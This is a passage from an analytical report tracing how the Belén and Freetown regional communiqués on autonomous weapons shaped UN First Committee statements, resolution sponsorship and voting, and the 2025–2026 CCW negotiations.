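The written replies of 2024 had no such time limit, but their gaps are wider. The Secretary-General's report prints the replies received by 25 May 2024, five weeks after the Freetown conference. No CARICOM member sent one, not even Trinidad and Tobago, which had hosted the Caribbean conference. Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone were the only African states to reply individually. Sierra Leone and Nigeria joined a reply by 14 states, most of them Latin American. Ghana and South Africa sent nothing in time. The Assembly had also invited regional organisations to contribute, and the European Union appears in the report, but ECOWAS and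 CARICOM do not.

The short interval partly explains this for West Africa, and the UN posted late replies online. But the representatives in Freetown had just committed to advancing common positions, and it would have taken little work to send the communiqué to New York, as the Ibero-American states did with theirs.

### Shared wording

Many phrases that the communiqués share with later speeches, such as "prohibitions and regulations", are too common to prove that the speeches drew on the communiqués. Another such phrase is the list of "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical" concerns. CARICOM and Côte d'Ivoire used nearly the same list in October 2023, and Sierra Leone used it in 2025. The Assembly's 2023 resolution lists the same five words in the same order, so they are part of the UN's common vocabulary on the subject.

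Speaking for CARICOM, Jamaica's ambassador, Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*, called for a treaty prohibiting "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons, repeating the wording of the declaration that CARICOM states had adopted a month earlier. He also repeated the declaration's concern that criminals and terrorists might acquire these weapons. However, he did not ask for the declaration's other ban, on systems that apply force against people. CARICOM's request in New York was therefore narrower than both its regional declaration and Kiribati's request that month.

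Sierra Leone, which hosted the Freetown conference, echoed it most clearly. On 9 October 2025, in *United Nations General Assembly 80th Session First Committee General Debate*, foreign ministry official Fawundu (2025) spoke of the importance of the "Path Towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument". The phrase is almost exactly the end of the conference's official theme, as Bio read it out in his opening speech. Fawundu attributed it to General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked for states' views but set out no path to negotiations. Whoever drafted the speech probably merged the resolution with the conference theme.

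Fawundu mentioned in the same sentence that Sierra Leone was chairing ECOWAS, but he did not name the communiqué that ECOWAS representatives had adopted in Freetown 18 months earlier. Under the test of influence, his statement counts as distinctive wording without a citation.

Some regional language also reached the UN's summary of the 2024 replies. The summary reports that emerging technologies could "raise questions about the role of humans in war", which closely follows the opening of the Ibero-American text. It adds that several states wanted regional cooperation "in order to advance common positions", another phrase from that text. The joint reply is a likely source for both, although other governments may have written something similar. The summary lists the conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone among those that states had welcomed. It mentions the Ibero-American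 communiqué, but neither the Belén nor the Freetown text.

### New demands

CARICOM's statement of 2 October 2023 is the best evidence of a change in either region. Before 2023 the members had said almost nothing about autonomous weapons. Wallace presented their position as new, saying that they were "proud to announce" that they were joining the effort to negotiate a treaty. The members acknowledged the work of the CCW but wanted to broaden the discussion so that more states could take part.

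It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the Belén Communiqué. Wallace cited the CARICOM Declaration but did not mention Belén. CARICOM also aligned itself with the Non-Aligned Movement, which had long wanted a binding instrument. By then, the Secretary-General and campaigners were pressing for one too.

The Belén conference can still reasonably be given some of the credit. Article 36 wrote at the time that the communiqué made political work outside the CCW normal, and CARICOM's request for a broader discussion is consistent with that. Eleven CARICOM members had taken part in the Belén conference, and Costa Rica's ambassador spoke at CARICOM's own conference in Port of Spain. Most plausibly, Belén introduced these governments to the subject and they settled their policy in Port of Spain.

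Haiti's national statement adds little to this. Haiti, which is not a party to the CCW, had taken part in the Belén conference and told the committee in October 2023 that it supported new binding rules. Connolly wrote in WILPF's newsletter that some states were taking this position for the first time, but she did not name them all. Haiti may well have been one of them, but the position CARICOM had announced days earlier already covered it. Colombia and Venezuela, which she mentioned alongside Haiti, had been on the campaigners' list of states seeking a ban since at least 2019.

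The main African example of a possible new demand comes from Equatorial Guinea, which is outside both the CCW and ECOWAS. In October 2023 it asked states to "adopt new legally binding rules". This request cannot have resulted from the Freetown conference, which took place six months later.

The 2023 speeches of ECOWAS members are a useful baseline for judging the Freetown communiqué's influence. Côte d'Ivoire wanted states to act urgently to prevent the development and use of weapons that can apply lethal force without human intervention, but did not ask for a treaty. Burkina Faso, Senegal and Togo spoke about small arms instead. Togo's speech is recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2023). A call for a treaty from one of these four after April 2024 would be better evidence of that influence than any statement from Sierra Leone, which had wanted a treaty since at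 least 2021.

Sierra Leone made one request in 2025 that is not in the communiqué. Fawundu stressed the urgency of developing subregional standards for the "procurement, transfer, and deployment" of autonomous weapons. The request follows from the fears about trafficking expressed in the communiqué, but it also implies that West African armies will buy and use some of these weapons, which would be compatible with regulation but not with a complete ban.

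Inter Press Service reported that the Freetown conference was a response to the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, so some of the language that later UN speeches appear to take from its communiqué may have originated at the UN.

Campaigners mentioned the conference more readily than governments did. In its First Committee statement, Stop Killer Robots (2024) praised Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Austria for hosting meetings and counted more than 120 states in favour of negotiations. Because support was so broad, a new call for a treaty in 2024 or later is weaker evidence of regional influence than CARICOM's call in 2023.

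### The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement

African states outside ECOWAS could already support a treaty through the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, which had both called for one well before the Freetown communiqué. A delegation that aligns with a group's statement adopts the group's position and can use its own few minutes of speaking time for other matters.

In October 2023, South Africa aligned itself with both groups and then spoke about cluster munitions, ammunition and the arms trade. Mauritania also aligned itself with both and focused on small arms. Lesotho aligned itself with the Non-Aligned Movement but went further in its own remarks, saying that autonomous weapons do not comply with humanitarian law and "should not be developed or used".

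Egypt aligned itself with both groups as well as the Arab Group, and stressed human responsibility for the use of lethal weapons. According to the United Nations press summary, its delegate told the committee on 1 November that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. Egypt was on the 2019 list of states seeking a ban, but it did not ask for a treaty in its October speech.

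All these speeches came before Freetown, so they show which channels African states were using but not whether the communiqué later replaced those channels. Sierra Leone's 2025 speech suggests that it did not, since even the host began by aligning itself with the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement. ECOWAS members spoke for the African Group in both years, Nigeria in 2023 and Guinea-Bissau in 2025, but they were delivering a common position, which does not mean that the rest of Africa had endorsed the Freetown text. South Africa and Egypt do not belong to ECOWAS and would gain little by citing its communiqué, because their own groups had already made the same demand.

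## What states of the two regions sponsored, voted for and proposed

### From Belén to a UN resolution

Costa Rica made the most direct link between a regional communiqué and action at the UN. In its speech to the General Assembly in September 2023, it announced that, "in accordance with what was agreed in the Belem communique", it would submit a draft resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico.

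The Belén communiqué probably did more to bring Latin American and Caribbean governments into the effort to pass a resolution than to start it. At Belén the states agreed to promote negotiations and to discuss possible recommendations for multilateral forums, but they did not agree to submit a resolution. Austria had read out the joint statement of 70 states the year before and might have moved on to a resolution anyway.

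Austria submitted the draft, L.56, on 11 October 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). The United Nations catalogue lists 27 original sponsors, six of them from the two regions: Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone. Another 16 states became sponsors later, including Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Honduras.

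The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 December as Resolution 78/241. The preamble acknowledges the "important contribution" of several conferences, including those in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago. It gives their hosts and dates but does not mention the texts the conferences adopted.

### What the Assembly asked for

| Resolution | Main request | Regional conferences named | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Assembly vote |
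|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Two days of open consultations in New York | Philippines, Sierra Leone | 161, 3, 13 | 166 in favour |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the Geneva group's work "with a view to future negotiations" | None in the draft | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

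None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, although the states at Belén and Freetown had called for urgent ones. In 2024, United Nations members only noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, and asked the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva to finish its work on the elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025. The 2025 United Nations draft noted calls to "commence" negotiations, without the word "urgently", and included the Secretary-General's remark that the CCW work was moving in the right direction.

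Stop Killer Robots blamed a small number of highly militarised states for demanding changes that narrowed the 2024 text, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). These changes helped keep the majority large, but they also make a vote in favour weak evidence of support for a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 draft while telling the committee that it was not the right time to negotiate a binding instrument.

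Some of the 2024 resolution's content may have come from the Freetown conference. The sponsors listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, warned that the weapons could worsen existing conflicts and reach "unauthorized recipients", and called for help to close digital divides. None of these points is in the 2023 resolution, and West African representatives had raised similar ones at the conference in April 2024. Sierra Leone, which hosted the conference, also sponsored the resolution and could have proposed them. But Caribbean states had also raised diversion and the needs of small countries, and "unauthorized recipients" is a standard phrase in arms control. Colombia and Egypt had used it in the committee in 2023 when speaking about other weapons.

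### Who sponsored the resolutions

Sponsoring a resolution is better evidence of commitment than voting for it, because a government has to volunteer before the vote.

| Year | All sponsors | Latin American and Caribbean | CARICOM members among them | African | ECOWAS members among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 27 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 31 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

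The clearest change came in the Caribbean in 2023. Only one CARICOM member, the Bahamas, had joined the 2022 statement, but five sponsored the resolution a year later. All five had taken part in the Belén conference, and they sponsored the draft within weeks of the Caribbean conference in Port of Spain. The increase did not last. Only Trinidad and Tobago sponsored all three resolutions, and it was joined by Antigua and Barbuda in 2024 and Barbados in 2025.

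Sponsorship did not increase comparably in West Africa after the Freetown conference. Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone had already sponsored the 2023 resolution. In November 2024, seven months after the conference, Sierra Leone was the only ECOWAS sponsor, and Malawi was the only other African one. Cabo Verde sponsored again in 2025, according to the list in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). No ECOWAS member became a sponsor for the first time in 2024 or 2025.

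ECOWAS states sponsor resolutions as a bloc on subjects that matter to all of them. On the morning in 2023 when the committee voted on autonomous weapons, it also adopted a draft on illegal small arms that Nigeria had submitted on behalf of all ECOWAS members. ECOWAS states have not done the same for autonomous weapons, although their representatives promised in Freetown to advance common positions.

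The number of Latin American sponsors grew from six in 2023 to seven in 2024 and ten in 2025. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico were sponsors in all three years. Brazil was a sponsor in 2024 and 2025, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela joined in 2025.

Brazil chaired the Geneva group in 2022 and 2023, when it neither signed the joint statement nor sponsored the resolution. It became a sponsor once the Netherlands took over the chair. Its role as chair can therefore explain the change without either communiqué.

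Many long-standing supporters of a treaty never sponsored a resolution in these three years. Of the seven Latin American members of the Group of 11, only Costa Rica and Ecuador did. Argentina, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay did not, and neither did Nigeria. Several of these states preferred to pursue a treaty in Geneva, so their not sponsoring does not mean that they opposed one.

### Votes and dissent

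In the First Committee in 2023, 29 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states and 47 of the 54 African states voted for the draft. None abstained. Mali and Niger voted against it, along with Belarus, India and Russia. The other nine states in the two regions did not vote. The Gambia later told the secretariat that it had meant to vote in favour.

Support was therefore already near its maximum five months before the Freetown conference, so the communiqué could do little to increase it. Later totals barely changed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 total, which is one state fewer than in 2023.

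The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the 2023 draft. Mali voted the same way as Russia and Belarus on all 11 and on the draft as a whole, which suggests that it was following Russia's position. It opposed the paragraphs on human rights, on the regional conferences, on inviting the views of civil society and on keeping the subject on the agenda, and abstained on the other seven. Niger abstained on every paragraph, then voted against the whole draft. Burkina Faso voted for the draft and nine of the paragraphs, but did not vote on those about human rights and the regional conferences.

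The paragraph on the conferences passed by 147 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, including Cuba and Nicaragua. Cuba had taken part in the Belén conference and did not explain its abstention in either of its statements that morning. The paragraph also praised meetings in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, so Cuba may have objected to those. Iran also abstained and complained of a reference to an event that had excluded some states. Cuba became a sponsor in 2025, when the draft no longer mentioned any conference.

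When the full Assembly voted in December 2023, Mali was still opposed. The United Nations voting record shows that Niger switched to abstaining, as did Madagascar and South Sudan, which had both voted in favour in committee. Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone did not vote even though they were sponsors, so a missing vote is not a sign of opposition.

Only three states voted against the 2024 draft in committee, so at least two of the five that opposed the 2023 resolution did not vote against this one. In the full Assembly, votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada brought the total in favour to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Each of these states had already voted for the 2023 resolution, in either the committee or the Assembly.

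In 2025 Burundi voted against a related General Assembly resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence, which the majority supported, and Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, according to a United Nations press summary. All three had voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023. The 2025 resolution covers a wider subject, so these votes do not establish that the three governments had changed their positions on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

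### The dispute over the forum

Russia's main objection in 2023 was that the resolution would undermine the Group of Governmental Experts. Its delegate called the group the "only and best forum" because it includes the states developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. He argued that moving the subject to the UN in New York would divide states. He also said that existing law was sufficient and that Russia opposed any binding instrument, so a change of forum would not have won its support for a treaty.

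Some states that favoured new rules shared part of the concern about the CCW process in Geneva. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report by the Secretary-General, as did Congo, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia and Niger. South Africa's delegate said that states should respect the CCW process, that the parties had already made their views known and that the report would be expensive. This position helps explain why South Africa did not send its views in time for the report.

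Argentina welcomed including states that do not usually take part in CCW discussions, but recalled its own proposal for a CCW protocol. Brazil thought the Geneva group "might benefit from fresher views" from a wider audience, and wanted to wait for the next CCW meeting before settling the group's mandate. Egypt was the most critical of the Geneva group. It regretted the group's minimal progress, blamed states that believed they could keep their dominance in the technology, and wanted the work done under UN auspices.

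The sponsors answered the complaint about a rival process mainly through their drafting. In 2023 they stressed the need to address the problem "in particular through" the Geneva group. In 2024 they required the New York consultations to support the group's mandate, invited its chair to brief the participants and encouraged more states to join the CCW. Stop Killer Robots observed that the main sponsors had gone to some lengths to make the 2024 resolution complement the CCW. But this drafting also kept the resolutions well short of the negotiations that both communiqués sought.

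### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations let every UN member discuss autonomous weapons outside the CCW. They opened with speakers from Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which had hosted the Belén and Freetown conferences, and with a session on regional conferences. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 participating states, about half the UN membership.

In November 2025, Russia's delegate told the First Committee that the New York consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). He was arguing against similar talks on military AI. Attendance partly supports his complaint, since fewer states came to New York than belong to the CCW. However, the consultations were also open to states outside the convention, which have no vote in Geneva.

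In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not order a second round. It left the next step to the CCW parties.

### Geneva in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts had been developing a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for an instrument, revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which quotes the statement, Brazil's group grew to 47 countries over the following year, and the African Group also supported negotiating on the text. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer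 Robots (2026).

Most of these governments had already demanded a treaty, but they now had a specific text to negotiate on, which neither communiqué had provided.

On 5 September 2026, the 128 countries agreed on the experts' text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with it. Seven states, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama, proposed launching negotiations. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported.

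The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference ended with a compromise on 21 November, after five days of talks and a night of negotiations. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien Thöni, said the participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The states left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

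The decision gave the two regions part of what they had asked for. States will now draft an instrument, but the communiqués had called for a binding one. The drafting also stays in a forum where a single party can block the result and states outside the convention cannot take part in deciding on it.
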